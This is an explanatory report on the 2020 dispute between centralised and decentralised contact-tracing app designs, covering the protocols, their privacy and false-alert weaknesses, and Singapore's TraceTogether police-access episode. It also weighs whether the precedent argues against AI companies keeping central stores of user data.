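# Centralised and decentralised contact tracing as a precedent for how AI companies handle user data

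## Contact-tracing apps and the argument drawn from them for AI

A contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth to record nearby phones, so that people can learn when they have spent time close to someone infected. Many governments introduced such apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. Singapore released one of the first, TraceTogether, on 20 March 2020. Within weeks, governments and researchers in Europe were disagreeing over whether contacts should be matched on a central server or on each phone. Their dispute bears on whether companies that build AI systems need to collect their users' data centrally to train and monitor those systems.

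Contact tracing is much older than phones. Public health officials interview a person who has caught an infectious disease, work out whom that person may have exposed, and advise those contacts to quarantine, take a test or otherwise avoid passing the disease on. By March 2020 the method was failing in many countries. Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, attribute this to the number of cases, how fast the virus spread, and the large share of infected people who had no symptoms but could still infect others. Interviews also depend on memory, and patients cannot name strangers they were near in a shop or on a train.

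Phones promised faster warnings and a way to reach those strangers. Most people already carried one, whereas new hardware would have taken too long to make and hand out. The Bluetooth apps all recorded contacts in roughly the same way. Each phone broadcasts an ephemeral identifier, a random-looking code that it replaces after some minutes. Other phones in range store the code along with the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance. The method needs no location data. After a diagnosis, the stored codes make it possible to find people who were near the patient for long enough to matter. (Human tracers typically look for contacts of more than 15 minutes within two metres.)

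The designs differ in whether a server or each user's phone determines who is at risk. In a centralised design, the server issues the identifiers and can link each one to a user. When a user tests positive, their phone uploads the identifiers it has received from other phones, and the server determines who is at risk and notifies them. In a decentralised design, each phone makes its own identifiers. When a user tests positive, their phone uploads the keys behind the identifiers it has broadcast. A server publishes those keys, and every other phone checks them against the identifiers it has received and calculates its user's risk.

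The names "centralised" and "decentralised" are both misleading. In a centralised app, the phone kept its list of contacts until its owner tested positive. *An Empirical Assessment of Global COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications* (2020) describes a central server that collected contact records only from diagnosed users, although those records also covered the healthy people they had met. The name wrongly suggests a database that logs every meeting as it happens, and Meyer (2020), in *Controversy around privacy splits Europe’s push to build COVID-19 contact-tracing apps*, described the system to Fortune readers in roughly those terms. Decentralised apps also needed a server, despite their name, to check that a diagnosis was genuine and to pass on the keys.

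### The dispute of April to June 2020

Much of the European work began in a single consortium, Pan-European Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing (PEPP-PT), which started on 1 April 2020 and offered governments the technology for national apps. One group of participants, led from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, published the first version of a decentralised protocol, DP-3T, on 3 April. Other participants preferred a central server. On its project page, the DP-3T group called the consortium a "loose umbrella" and warned against treating it as a single design.

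On 10 April Apple (2020) announced a joint project with Google. The two companies planned to release a programming interface for health authorities' apps in May, and to build Bluetooth contact tracing into their phone operating systems in the following months. Those systems ran 99% of the world's smartphones, according to The Star (2020). The project produced the Google/Apple Exposure Notification system (GAEN), a decentralised design very similar to DP-3T.

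On 16 April PEPP-PT removed all mention of DP-3T from its website without telling the group, and later blamed bad communication. Within days EPFL, ETH Zurich, the Belgian university KU Leuven and the German security research centre CISPA had left the consortium. They objected to its secrecy as much as to its use of a central server. Carmela Troncoso of EPFL told CoinDesk that the group could not belong to an organisation that was "not transparent on how decisions are made". The Register's *Contact-tracing or contact sport* reproduced a post in which her colleague Marcel Salathé complained that he no longer knew what the project stood for.

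PEPP-PT's founder, Hans-Christian Boos, answered that countries should be free to choose between protocols. Inria, the French national institute for digital research, published its own centralised protocol and called the contrast between centralised and decentralised systems "misleading", since in its view no realistic system could be fully decentralised. Supporters of a central server expected it to yield better epidemiological models, and the South China Morning Post's *Germany flips to Apple-Google approach on smartphone contact tracing for coronavirus* pointed out that it would be more directly useful to the tracing teams already telephoning people and knocking on doors.

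On 20 April about 300 researchers from more than 25 countries published the *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020). They did not name PEPP-PT, but James Larus of EPFL, who helped to write the text, confirmed to CoinDesk that they meant its proposal and Inria's. Their main fear was function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the original one. Anyone with access to a record of who had met whom, whether a state, a company or a hacker, could spy on people's lives with it. The signatories wanted governments to reject systems that could reconstruct such a record, and they set out four principles:

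- An app should serve only the containment of COVID-19 and should be incapable of collecting more data than that requires.
- Its protocol and code should be open to public analysis.
- Where developers can build a function in several ways, they should choose the most privacy-preserving one unless they can justify another.
- Use should be voluntary, and the operators should be able to switch the system off and delete all data after the crisis.

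Germany still backed PEPP-PT on Friday 24 April. Two days later its health minister, Jens Spahn, and the head of the chancellery, Helge Braun, announced a decentralised app instead. DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) attributes the change to pressure over privacy. Silicon Republic's *Apple’s refusal to budge sees Germany favour decentralised contact tracing* (2020) cites a government source who gave Reuters a different reason, that Apple would not change the iPhone settings that obstructed a centralised app.

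The British change took longer and is better documented. The government had been developing a centralised app since 7 March and began piloting it on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. A day later it started work on a second version that used the Google/Apple system, and field trials then compared the two. Gould and Bailie (2020) reported the results to ministers in *NHS COVID 19 App*, an internal memo of 15 June that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry has since published. The centralised app detected 69% of contact events on Android phones and 4% on iPhones, where a fault meant it could transmit identifiers but not receive them. The Google/Apple version detected 99% on both.

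The Apple-Google version was worse at measuring distance. According to BBC News' *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model*, it sometimes could not distinguish a phone one metre away in a pocket from one three metres away in a hand. Gould, who ran the health service's digital unit, and Bailie, of the Test and Trace programme, considered neither version ready for release. They recommended dropping the centralised one because attempts to fix its iPhone fault had failed and the distance problem looked easier to solve. Three days later Hancock, the health secretary, announced the decision; France kept its centralised app. In *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, Hancock (2020) told the press that the government's own app would not work "because Apple won't change their system".

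Neither reversal is good evidence that the privacy argument alone persuades governments. The British government reversed course because of detection rates, which depended on what Apple permitted, and accounts of the German reversal conflict.

### Lessons for other technologies

Soon after the British decision, Savona (2020), a social scientist at the University of Sussex, considered its implications for data governance more widely in *The Saga of the Covid-19 Contact Tracing Apps*. She thought that the dispute over protocols was only part of the issue and that privacy was perhaps "a misleading target". In her view, people should be able to understand what a digital tool does, how well it works and what a central data store entails before they decide to install it. She also wanted the law to protect human rights in general, through primary legislation, an independent oversight body and clear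 rules on secondary uses of health data, such as research. She warned that poorer and more vulnerable people, who are often the least able to use such tools, should not suffer for not using them.

She was also concerned about Google and Apple, which she suspected stood to gain a new trove of data even from a decentralised system. She offers this as a caution, and it is hard to reconcile with her statement that the companies could not access personal data that stayed on users' phones. Her point about accountability is stronger. Early surveys suggested that people were more comfortable with the two companies handling their data than with their governments doing so, although the companies are far less accountable to the public. She wanted international regulation and rejected corporate ethics boards as a substitute.

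Troncoso and colleagues, who had designed DP-3T, drew a narrower lesson in 2022. They stress that their system not only collected little information but also ensured that it could be used only to notify contacts. They think the same philosophy, "centered on limiting the purpose of applications", could apply to other new technologies, especially ones with uncertain effects. Data protection lawyers call this purpose limitation. A company can also promise it, or a parliament can legislate for it, but policies and laws change. Such a change has much less effect if nobody has collected the data.

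Neither Savona nor Troncoso and colleagues discuss the training of AI models, and published work that applies the precedent to AI companies appears to be scarce. The closest link is *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a Canadian app that would pass warnings between phones in a decentralised way and use machine learning to estimate each user's risk from symptoms, medical conditions and encounters. Although the researchers favoured decentralisation on principle, they planned a pooled store of user data because they needed records from many people to train the model. Users could volunteer their data under a pseudonym, and an independent non-profit with a mission limited to the epidemic would hold it. The Canadian government declined to endorse the app, and the team never released it to the public.

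Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, make a more general argument based on what they call the copy problem. Usually, nothing technical stops someone who receives a copy of data from doing anything they like with it. Cryptographic and related tools can let a provider process data without seeing it. They argue that as these tools mature, the claim that a service needs a copy of its users' data will lose legitimacy. They conceded that the field then still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use.

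### What user data means for an AI company

For the operator of a chatbot or coding assistant, user data is mainly the text of conversations. It also includes uploaded files and images, clicks that rate an answer or request another, and, where the system operates a computer for someone, a record of screens and actions. Much of this is more revealing than anything a contact-tracing app broadcast, since an ephemeral identifier means little to anyone who cannot link it to a phone. A conversation about an illness or dismissal from a job is sensitive in itself and may reveal who wrote it even without a name.

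A company can use such data for training, which means adjusting a model to improve its future performance. This requires patterns across many users, and the company seldom needs to know what any particular person wrote. It can also use the data for monitoring, which means checking how people use the system, and how the system behaves, for signs of harm. For monitoring, the company needs to find particular cases, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, and it may want to act on them. Both uses fit what Trask and colleagues call an aggregation flow, in which the party that gathers the information intends to learn something from it, whether a broad trend or a single rare case. A technique that hides individuals inside a total may work very well for training but be useless for finding a particular case.

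### The argument in five premises

The argument from contact tracing to AI has no standard published form. A reconstruction would conclude that AI companies should, wherever they can, train and monitor their systems without building central stores of raw user records. It needs five premises:

1. Central stores of sensitive records leak, or people misuse them.
2. Developers can accomplish the task without such a store at an acceptable cost.
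3. People trust the safer design more and use it more.
4. AI training and monitoring resemble contact tracing in the relevant respects.
5. Someone can impose the design, and outsiders can check it.

The claim about leaks and misuse motivates the argument. In April 2020 it was largely a forecast, because the open letter's signatories were reasoning from what a server would make possible. The better evidence is what operators, police forces and intruders later did with the data.

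Some drawbacks of the decentralised approach were clear from the start. BBC News noted that epidemiologists would have less data under the Google/Apple system, and Gould and Bailie expected that apps which share no user data would be hard to evaluate in live use. An AI developer who cannot read conversations would similarly struggle to find out where a model goes wrong.

The DP-3T researchers put great weight on trust. Larus told CoinDesk that the group did not favour decentralisation merely on principle, saying "we need to be able to convince the general public." Christophe Fraser, an Oxford epidemiologist in PEPP-PT, had said that at least 60% of the population would have to install an app for it to work as intended, and Michael Veale of DP-3T replied that only maximal trust could persuade that many people to install one voluntarily. The case for decentralisation could be made without assuming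 that trust raises uptake, since protection against abuse is worth having even if users never notice it. The harm avoided would then have to be enough to justify the design's drawbacks, because higher uptake could not be counted as a benefit.

The main difficulty with the argument is whether the two cases are similar enough. The designers of contact-tracing apps knew in advance that they only had to detect whether a phone had been close enough, for long enough, to an infected person's phone, so they could leave out any data that did not help with this. Developers who train a general-purpose model often do not know beforehand which data will be useful. Monitoring differs in another way. People warned by a tracing app had an interest in the warning, so the phone could deliver it privately without anyone else knowing. Someone using an AI system to prepare a crime will not pass an alert on to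 others. The comparison could therefore hold for training and fail for monitoring, or hold for only some kinds of each.

Enforcement was also unusual in 2020, because Google and Apple could deny governments the phone access that a centralised app needed. An AI company typically runs the model, the servers and the data store itself, so it would have to build any limit on its own data collection. Outside inspection would matter a great deal, but it is hard even under good conditions. DP-3T published its code, yet Troncoso and colleagues observed that most users could not verify an app and found it hard to believe that it was not collecting their data.

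## How each design matched contacts, and what the server learned

Suppose that Alice and Bob, who do not know each other, share a train carriage for 20 minutes on a Monday. On Thursday Alice tests positive for COVID-19. She cannot give a human tracer Bob's name, so any warning has to reach him through their phones. Both phones run the same app, and each has stored the ephemeral identifiers that the other broadcast. A centralised app uses the record on Alice's phone to identify the contact, while a decentralised app uses the record on Bob's. Most of the differences in privacy and security between the two designs come from this choice.

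### Matching on a server: BlueTrace and ROBERT

Singapore's TraceTogether used a protocol called BlueTrace, in which a server sends each phone identifiers in advance. If a user, Alice, is diagnosed, she can let her phone upload the identifiers it received from nearby phones while she may have been contagious. If the server finds that another user, Bob, was near her for long enough, it starts the process of notifying him. The DP-3T white paper, *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), points out that a server that sends the alerts has to identify the people at risk.

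Inria and the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC designed a second centralised protocol, ROBERT, in which the server does not contact Bob. France used it for its national app, StopCovid, from 2 June 2020. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, reconstruct its steps from the specification and the published code. When Bob installs the app, the server assigns him a permanent number, which is a pseudonym and does not contain his name. It then makes his Bluetooth identifiers by encrypting that number together with the number of the current time slot:

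identifier = Encrypt(server key; time slot, Bob's permanent number)

Nobody without the server key can tell that two of these identifiers belong to the same person. Bob's phone broadcasts each one with the time and a short authentication code. Alice's phone rejects any broadcast that arrives more than a few seconds late, and the server can later use the code to detect forgeries.

When Alice tests positive, the health authority gives her a QR code that authorises an upload. Her phone sends the code to the server, along with the identifiers it received and when it received them. The server decrypts each identifier to obtain Bob's permanent number and the time slot. It compares the slot with the time Alice's phone reported, verifies the authentication code, and adds the slot to a list of Bob's exposures. Bob's phone regularly requests his status from the server, which calculates a risk score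 from the list and returns "1" if the score exceeds a threshold and "0" if it does not. Bob does not find out when or where the contact happened.

Only Alice has to consent to this upload, although it consists entirely of other people's identifiers.

### Matching on the phone: DP-3T and GAEN

In the basic version of DP-3T, Alice's phone starts from a random secret key and replaces it every day with a new one:

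SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))

Here SK(t) is the key for day t, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who has Monday's key can work out Tuesday's, but cannot work out Sunday's. The phone derives all of a day's identifiers from that day's key:

EphID(1) ‖ … ‖ EphID(n) = PRG(PRF(SK(t), "broadcast key"))

The inner function, PRF, combines the key with a fixed public phrase to make a new secret. The outer function, PRG, expands that secret into a long random-looking string, which the phone cuts into 16-byte identifiers. The phone broadcasts these in random order for L minutes each, so it needs n = 1440/L of them a day, or 96 when L is 15. During the train journey, Bob's phone receives two or three of Alice's identifiers and stores each with the signal strength and the date.

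Suppose the health authority decides that Alice became contagious on Monday. Once it has authorised the upload, her phone sends the server Monday's key and the date. The phone then replaces that key with a new random one, because anyone could otherwise calculate its future identifiers. The server publishes the uploaded key, and Bob's phone downloads it along with those of other patients. Bob's phone hashes it to get the keys for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and regenerates all 384 identifiers for the four days. A match counts only if his phone received the identifier on the right day and before the server published the key. The phone uses the matches to estimate how long Bob was near Alice and how close they were, and alerts him if the result passes a threshold set by the health authority. The server's operator does not find out that Bob received an alert.

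The basic version needs only 36 bytes to cover a patient's whole contagious period. However, anyone who downloads the key can see that all 384 identifiers came from the same person. The white paper therefore offers a second version, in which every identifier comes from its own random seed. The server publishes hashes of these identifiers in a compact table called a Cuckoo filter. Bob's phone can test whether the table contains an identifier it has received, but nobody can read off the full list. Alice can also leave out periods she considers sensitive, such as Friday night. This version needs 2,880 bytes per patient. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases in a day, each phone would have had to download about 17 megabytes, compared with 0.19 for the basic version. As a compromise, a third version has the phone pick a new seed every few hours. With four-hour windows, the same day in Germany would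 have required 2.9 megabytes.

GAEN is close to this third version, with a one-day window. The phone generates a new random key every 24 hours instead of hashing the old one, and derives a new identifier from it every 10 minutes, or 144 a day. Alice uploads a separate key for each contagious day. The published keys do not by themselves reveal that Monday's and Tuesday's belong to the same patient, but each key still links all of that day's identifiers. Troncoso and colleagues recommended windows of two or four hours in the white paper, and noted that a one-day window gave up part of the benefit. GAEN also does the matching inside the phone's operating system, so the health authority's app has no access to the identifiers the phone receives.

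### What each party could learn

The comparison below draws mainly on the white paper, whose authors had a stake in the result. A "malicious neighbour" is a technically skilled person who modifies the app or sets up a Bluetooth receiver.

| Party | Centralised (BlueTrace, ROBERT) | Decentralised (DP-3T, GAEN) |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Which accounts were near a diagnosed user, and when; which account any recorded identifier belongs to | Keys of diagnosed users, and the internet addresses they uploaded from; nothing about their contacts |
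| Alice, diagnosed | Her own test result, but not whom the system warned | The same |
| Bob, exposed | That he is at risk | That he is at risk |
| Network eavesdropper | That Alice made an upload and so probably tested positive, unless other phones send dummy uploads | The same |
| Malicious neighbour | Whether a particular person tested positive, by using a separate account for each encounter | Which recorded identifiers came from diagnosed people, and when, without needing extra accounts |

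The strongest objection to the centralised designs is that the server's operator can build a graph of people's contacts. The operator learns from Alice's upload which accounts she was near. When another patient uploads a list that includes some of the same accounts, the operator can join the two lists. The graph grows with every diagnosis and includes people who never tested positive. The accounts may be pseudonyms, but Troncoso and colleagues warn that such graphs are easy to re-identify, because someone who already knows part of a person's social circle can look for the same pattern. Anyone with access to the data can also use it for other purposes, and Singapore's police later obtained access.

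ROBERT's designers foresaw this problem and suggested that phones upload through an anonymising network, so that the server could not tell which identifiers came from the same patient. Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL, thought that critics had exaggerated the danger. In *Centralized or Decentralized?* (Vaudenay, 2020) he argued that if the anonymous channels work, ROBERT's server learns only the pseudonyms of people who may have caught the virus. If they fail, it learns the contacts of those who reported a diagnosis, which he called "scary enough" but still far from the full graph. According to Morio and colleagues, nobody deployed such a network. The French system therefore lacked the protection that Vaudenay's more favourable assessment assumed.

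The server key creates a separate risk. Anyone who obtained it could decrypt the identifiers that a Bluetooth receiver had picked up at a station, and so follow any user's account from place to place, whether or not that person was ever ill. The first objection in *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design* (2020), published six days before the French app's release, was that breaking into a single server would expose every user in France. Vaudenay accepted that attacks of this kind were the main problem with centralised systems, and proposed changing the key regularly to limit the damage.

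In a decentralised system there is no such key to steal, and healthy users' identifiers remain unlinkable. The risk falls on people who report a diagnosis, because their keys become public. Suppose Alice's neighbour has modified the app to log exactly when it receives each identifier. Once Alice's key is published, the neighbour can see that the same infected person was nearby at 10:11 and 14:14. Many people may have been nearby at each time, but perhaps only Alice was there both times. In GAEN, the keys alone link sightings only within a single day. A shop or hotel could do the same with a receiver at the door and a record of its customers.

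Both designs also reveal information through the internet connection. Encryption hides the contents of an upload, but if only diagnosed people upload, an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network can infer a diagnosis from the traffic. The server also sees the uploader's internet address. The DP-3T team proposed that all phones send occasional dummy uploads so that real ones would not stand out, and recommended that the server not log addresses. Even in a decentralised system, users have to trust the server's operator not to log them. Troncoso and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not consider the uploaded keys sensitive, but that legal experts classed them as pseudonymous personal data under European law.

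Bluetooth itself can undo much of the privacy that changing identifiers provide. Phones transmit a hardware address alongside each identifier, and if that address stays the same, an observer can follow the phone no matter how often the identifier changes. The 2022 retrospective reports that many devices did not support rotating addresses. Some devices broadcast their owner's first name. When Vaudenay scanned an apartment building for Bluetooth devices, he found that a tenth of them were explicitly identifiable.

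### Vaudenay's criticism and the DP-3T team's answers

Vaudenay published his first critique, *Analysis of DP3T* (2020), on 8 April, five days after the protocol appeared. He asked whether its designers had taken for granted that centralisation is bad for privacy. Mobile network operators can already track everyone who carries a phone, and only the law prevents them from keeping or disclosing what they see. He argued that people who use a decentralised app still have to trust the operators, and also have to trust everyone around them.

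Vaudenay was particularly concerned about coercion. A phone in a decentralised system keeps the identifiers it has broadcast, or the means to recreate them, for about two weeks, whereas a phone in a centralised system can erase them after use. Someone with power over the owner, such as an employer or a violent partner, could demand to see them. In his second paper, of 6 May, Vaudenay pointed out that a user of a decentralised app could formally prove that they had met a person who was later diagnosed, and use the proof for blackmail or a lawsuit.

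He thought that neither design offered acceptable privacy and that any ranking of the two would be subjective. He argued that centralised systems endanger the anonymity of all users if the authority is malicious, while decentralised systems endanger the anonymity of diagnosed people "against anyone". He did see one practical advantage in having a server. To identify patients in a centralised system, an attacker has to register many accounts, and the operator can audit or limit registrations. In a decentralised system, an attacker only has to listen and download a public list, and nobody can detect the attack. He accused the DP-3T team of playing down such flaws while overstating those of their rivals, and criticised the open letter of 20 April for describing four decentralised proposals as privacy-preserving.

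Vaudenay also challenged the assumption that decentralisation encourages participation. An app needs people both to install it and to report a positive test. A cautious person who distrusts the authorities may refuse to install a centralised app, but might install a decentralised one and then refuse to report a diagnosis because the report would expose it to the public. Vaudenay inferred from a game-theoretic analysis that rational users who care a lot about privacy were more likely to both install the app and report a positive test under a centralised system. The analysis did not use data on what users did.

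The DP-3T team addressed most of these attacks in the 25 May version of their white paper. Their main reply was that no proximity-tracing system can fully hide who is infected. If a user met only one person all week and then receives an alert, the user knows who tested positive. An attacker can recreate this situation in any design by using a new account for each encounter. The team also considered who would be affected. Friends and family usually hear about a diagnosis directly, and an attacker cannot easily identify a stranger. That leaves people who share a routine with the attacker, such as passengers on the same daily bus or a supermarket cashier. Identifying them would require deliberate preparation and would probably break data protection law.

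They also proposed technical remedies. Shorter windows or independent seeds make it harder to link sightings. Phones could also do the matching inside a trusted execution environment, sealed hardware that hides data even from the phone's owner, and the server could encrypt the published keys so that only this hardware could read them. The team saw the hardware approach as an improvement for a later version, and Apple, Google and the phone manufacturers would have had to cooperate.

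These answers reduce the force of Vaudenay's criticism but do not remove it. The white paper concedes that an attacker on a decentralised system doesn't need multiple accounts and also learns the time of contact, both of which make identification easier. Its legal argument applies to centralised systems too, since a health authority that built a contact graph for other purposes would also be breaking the law. The better argument for decentralisation is that someone who takes over a central server can expose users across a whole country, whereas a neighbour with a receiver can expose only patients who pass within range. Much of the dispute was about whether people had more to fear from the authorities or from one another. Fraunhofer AISEC, ROBERT's co-designer, observed in *Pandemic Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) that the competing protocols assumed "fundamentally different adversary models".

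### False alerts

Attackers may also want to trigger false alerts for people who were never exposed. One false alert could keep a rival away from a job interview or a match, and many could make an app useless. Inria and Fraunhofer AISEC had cited resistance to malicious users as a reason for choosing a server. The abstract of *ROBERT* states that fully decentralised approaches "face important challenges" in this respect.

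Morio and colleagues tested the protocols for false alerts with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist. They modelled ROBERT as France used it, DP-3T as originally specified, and Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which used GAEN. They tried to prove, roughly, that a phone raises an alert only if it was near the phone of another person whom a health authority had judged contagious at that time. Whenever Tamarin found a counterexample, they added that type of attack to the claim as an exception, and they repeated this until Tamarin could prove the claim. This gave them 27 attack patterns, which together cover every possible false alert within the model.

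ROBERT was more vulnerable to deliberate false alerts than DP-3T or the German app. Suppose a group of pranksters wants to cause false alerts, and one of them tests positive. Under DP-3T as specified, they can alert the people who met that member. Under the German app, they can choose the member who met the most people and alert that person's contacts. Under ROBERT, they can pool every identifier the group has received and alert everyone who met any member.

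The two designs rely on different phones' records, which changes what an attacker has to do. ROBERT's server relies on the list that Alice's phone uploads, so a dishonest Alice can add identifiers to it and report a faint signal as a long, close contact. An attacker only needs to listen for identifiers, which is hard to detect. Morio and colleagues estimated that a dish antenna with a clear line of sight might pick them up from five kilometres away, although they knew of no measurements for this type of Bluetooth. In a decentralised system, the record is on Bob's phone, so the attacker has to transmit to it at close range for about 10 minutes.

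The French upload procedure made false alerts easier to send. When the researchers ran the published server code, it accepted more than a million identifiers in a single upload. The codes that authorised uploads were valid for eight days, and doctors could obtain them in batches, so a stolen sheet of codes would have been useful to an attacker. A stricter procedure could fix some of this, but whoever controls a ROBERT server could still send an alert to any user. An attacker who controls a decentralised server still depends on Bluetooth contact, though this difference is small if the attacker only wants to cause chaos, since almost every phone has been near some other phone.

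ROBERT resists replay attacks better than GAEN or the basic version of DP-3T. In these attacks, someone records identifiers in a place with many infected people, such as a hospital, and broadcasts them elsewhere later. Vaudenay imagined a black market in identifiers likely to belong to patients. ROBERT rejects an identifier after a few seconds. GAEN tolerates a delay of up to two hours, to allow for inaccurate phone clocks, and the basic version of DP-3T accepts a replay at any time that day. None of the three can stop an attacker from immediately relaying identifiers between two places.

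Morio and colleagues did not analyse privacy or missed alerts, so their ranking covers only part of the comparison. It also makes DP-3T look better than it was in practice, because they modelled the strictest upload procedure the DP-3T team had proposed, in which a phone commits to its keys before the test, and they knew of no country that had adopted it. Their results still weaken the case for ROBERT considerably, because a central server made it harder for users to identify patients but made mass false alerts easier to cause.

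### Designs between the two

Inria had called the contrast between centralised and decentralised systems misleading. This is partly true, because an app has to create identifiers, store contacts, match them and calculate a risk, and each step can happen in a different place. Even BlueTrace stores contacts on the phones, which is why the UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, describes it as a blend of both models. Vaudenay classified the designs by whether a patient uploads the identifiers received or those broadcast, and whether the server publishes its data to everyone or answers individual requests that it can monitor. He thought that researchers had studied only two of the four combinations in depth.

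Inria's own researchers proposed a "third way" in DESIRE, the successor to ROBERT. Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues (2020), in *DESIRE*, let phones generate the identifiers but left the matching and the risk score to the server. What the server matches is a secret token for each encounter, which the two phones create together by a standard method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange:

1. Alice's phone picks a secret number a and broadcasts gᵃ, where g is a public value. Bob's phone picks b and broadcasts gᵇ.
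2. Each phone combines its own secret with the value it received, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ. Someone who has recorded both broadcasts cannot feasibly calculate it.
3. Both phones hash gᵃᵇ in two ways to make two tokens. Alice's phone reserves the first for asking about her own status and the second for uploading if she tests positive. Bob's phone reserves them the other way round.
4. Alice tests positive and uploads the second token. Bob's phone sends the same token when it asks about his status. The server finds the match, calculates a score and answers "1" or "0".

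The server cannot identify the people in an encounter from its token. Each phone uses different tokens for queries and uploads, so the server also cannot link a user's upload to their earlier queries and work out their contacts. It keeps a record of each account's exposures, encrypted with a key held only on the user's phone. Other users never receive a list of patients' keys, so they cannot link a patient's movements as they can under DP-3T. Replay attacks also fail, because a token exists only if the two phones exchanged messages with each other.

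Castelluccia and colleagues kept the server to support public health management. If the score is calculated centrally, the authority can change the formula immediately as knowledge of the virus improves, and can limit alerts to the number its testing centres can handle. It also knows how many people have been exposed, which a fully decentralised system does not show unless its developers add telemetry. Castelluccia's team considered this kind of control essential to any practical system. The DP-3T team wanted an app only to warn contacts, and thought an emergency was the wrong time to combine an untested technology with the collection of research data.

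DESIRE had practical drawbacks. Each broadcast needs two Bluetooth packets, and as *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) points out, the phones register a contact only if each receives the other's messages. They also have to route their requests through proxies that hide their internet addresses from the server. Troncoso and colleagues accepted that the server could not reconstruct the contact graph if all of DESIRE's protections were in place, but they considered those protections difficult to implement. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) lists two more hybrids, ConTra Corona and EpiOne.

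*Privacy-Driven Classification of Contact Tracing Platforms* (Anwar and Anderson, 2025) later replaced the two categories with six: Fully Centralized, Subset Data, Bulletin Board, Indexed Data, Dedicated Servers and Custodian. The categories differ in where the system calculates risk and how far someone can trace its data back to particular users. Anwar and Anderson classified 18 platforms from 12 countries, reviewing them in July 2020, November 2020 and April 2021. They installed the apps where they could and otherwise relied on source code, policies and technical papers.

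The researchers then scored the platforms on 24 indicators, six each for privacy, security, functionality and governance. A platform received 1 for a feature that its documents clearly showed, 0 for one that was absent and 0.5 where the evidence was partial or missing. Two raters independently assessed one platform from each category to check the scoring. The researchers also recalculated the ranking with 1,000 random sets of weights to test whether it depended on weighting all indicators equally.

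The scores reflect what developers documented, and a platform that published little could still receive half marks. Anwar and Anderson also assumed a server that follows the protocol while trying to infer more than it should, so the ranking is of little use for judging the risk from a server that sends false alerts. No category came first on everything. Custodian and Bulletin Board, in which the server only publishes information for phones to check, consistently scored highest on privacy, while Fully Centralized made it easier to verify diagnoses and notify contacts.

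## What happened to the data collected under each design

The researchers who signed the open letter of April 2020 feared function creep most, but it need not have a sinister purpose. A detective who reads a contact record to solve a murder is doing useful work, but people supplied that record to stop a disease, and some of them might have refused had they known. Function creep differs from a leak, in which outsiders obtain the data, and from excessive collection, in which the operator gathers more than the original purpose requires.

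Three kinds of barrier can prevent function creep: a promise to use the data for only one purpose, a law that punishes officials who use it for another, and a design under which the data never exists in a usable form. A government can break the promise or change the law after it has collected the data.

### Singapore's promise and the law that replaced it

TraceTogether at first relied on a promise about how user data would be used. Its server held each user's phone number and, from June 2020, their national identity number. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, told Parliament that month that the health ministry would see a user's contacts only after a positive test. "This data is only used for contact tracing," Balakrishnan (2020) said in *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*.

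On 4 January 2021, Tan (2021), a minister of state for home affairs, told a member of Singapore's parliament in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) already let the police demand any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data. A day later, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data (Speech by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, Balakrishnan (2021) admitted that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he gave his assurance.

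He had known of the problem for about two months. In a later speech, summarised by Mothership (2021), he said that a member of the public had asked him in late October whether the police might use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him the code applied and the police had already made one request. He then began an internal review, but the public heard nothing until the question in Parliament. According to a note on the page, officials also updated MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020), a June 2020 description of the programme on the digital ministry's website, on 6 January 2021. In an opposition speech, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Lim (2021) argued that ministers could have avoided the furore by being clear about police powers from the start.

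The single request concerned a murder in May 2020. It produced nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app, as Tan (2021) explained in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*. There is no evidence that the police used anyone's contact record against them. The episode did damage trust, though how much is uncertain. *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle* (2021), an article in the Singapore civil service journal ETHOS, reports that people were less upset by the loss of privacy than by the broken assurance and the delay in admitting it. It also reports that some uninstalled the app or left at home their tracing tokens, small Bluetooth devices the government had issued to people who could not or did not want to use a phone. Balakrishnan countered that only 350 people had asked for their data to be deleted in the month after the disclosure, while 390,000 had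 joined. But joining is a weak measure of trust, and requesting deletion takes more effort than leaving a token at home.

In February 2021 Parliament replaced the promise with a law. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021), the law limited the use of identifiable data to contact tracing and investigations of seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and causing death. These limits overrode any other law, which the promise could not do. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison or both. Tan said that only officers of inspector rank or above could request data, and that the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve each request. The law still allowed researchers to use data that did not identify anyone, and it required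 public agencies to delete the rest after the pandemic.

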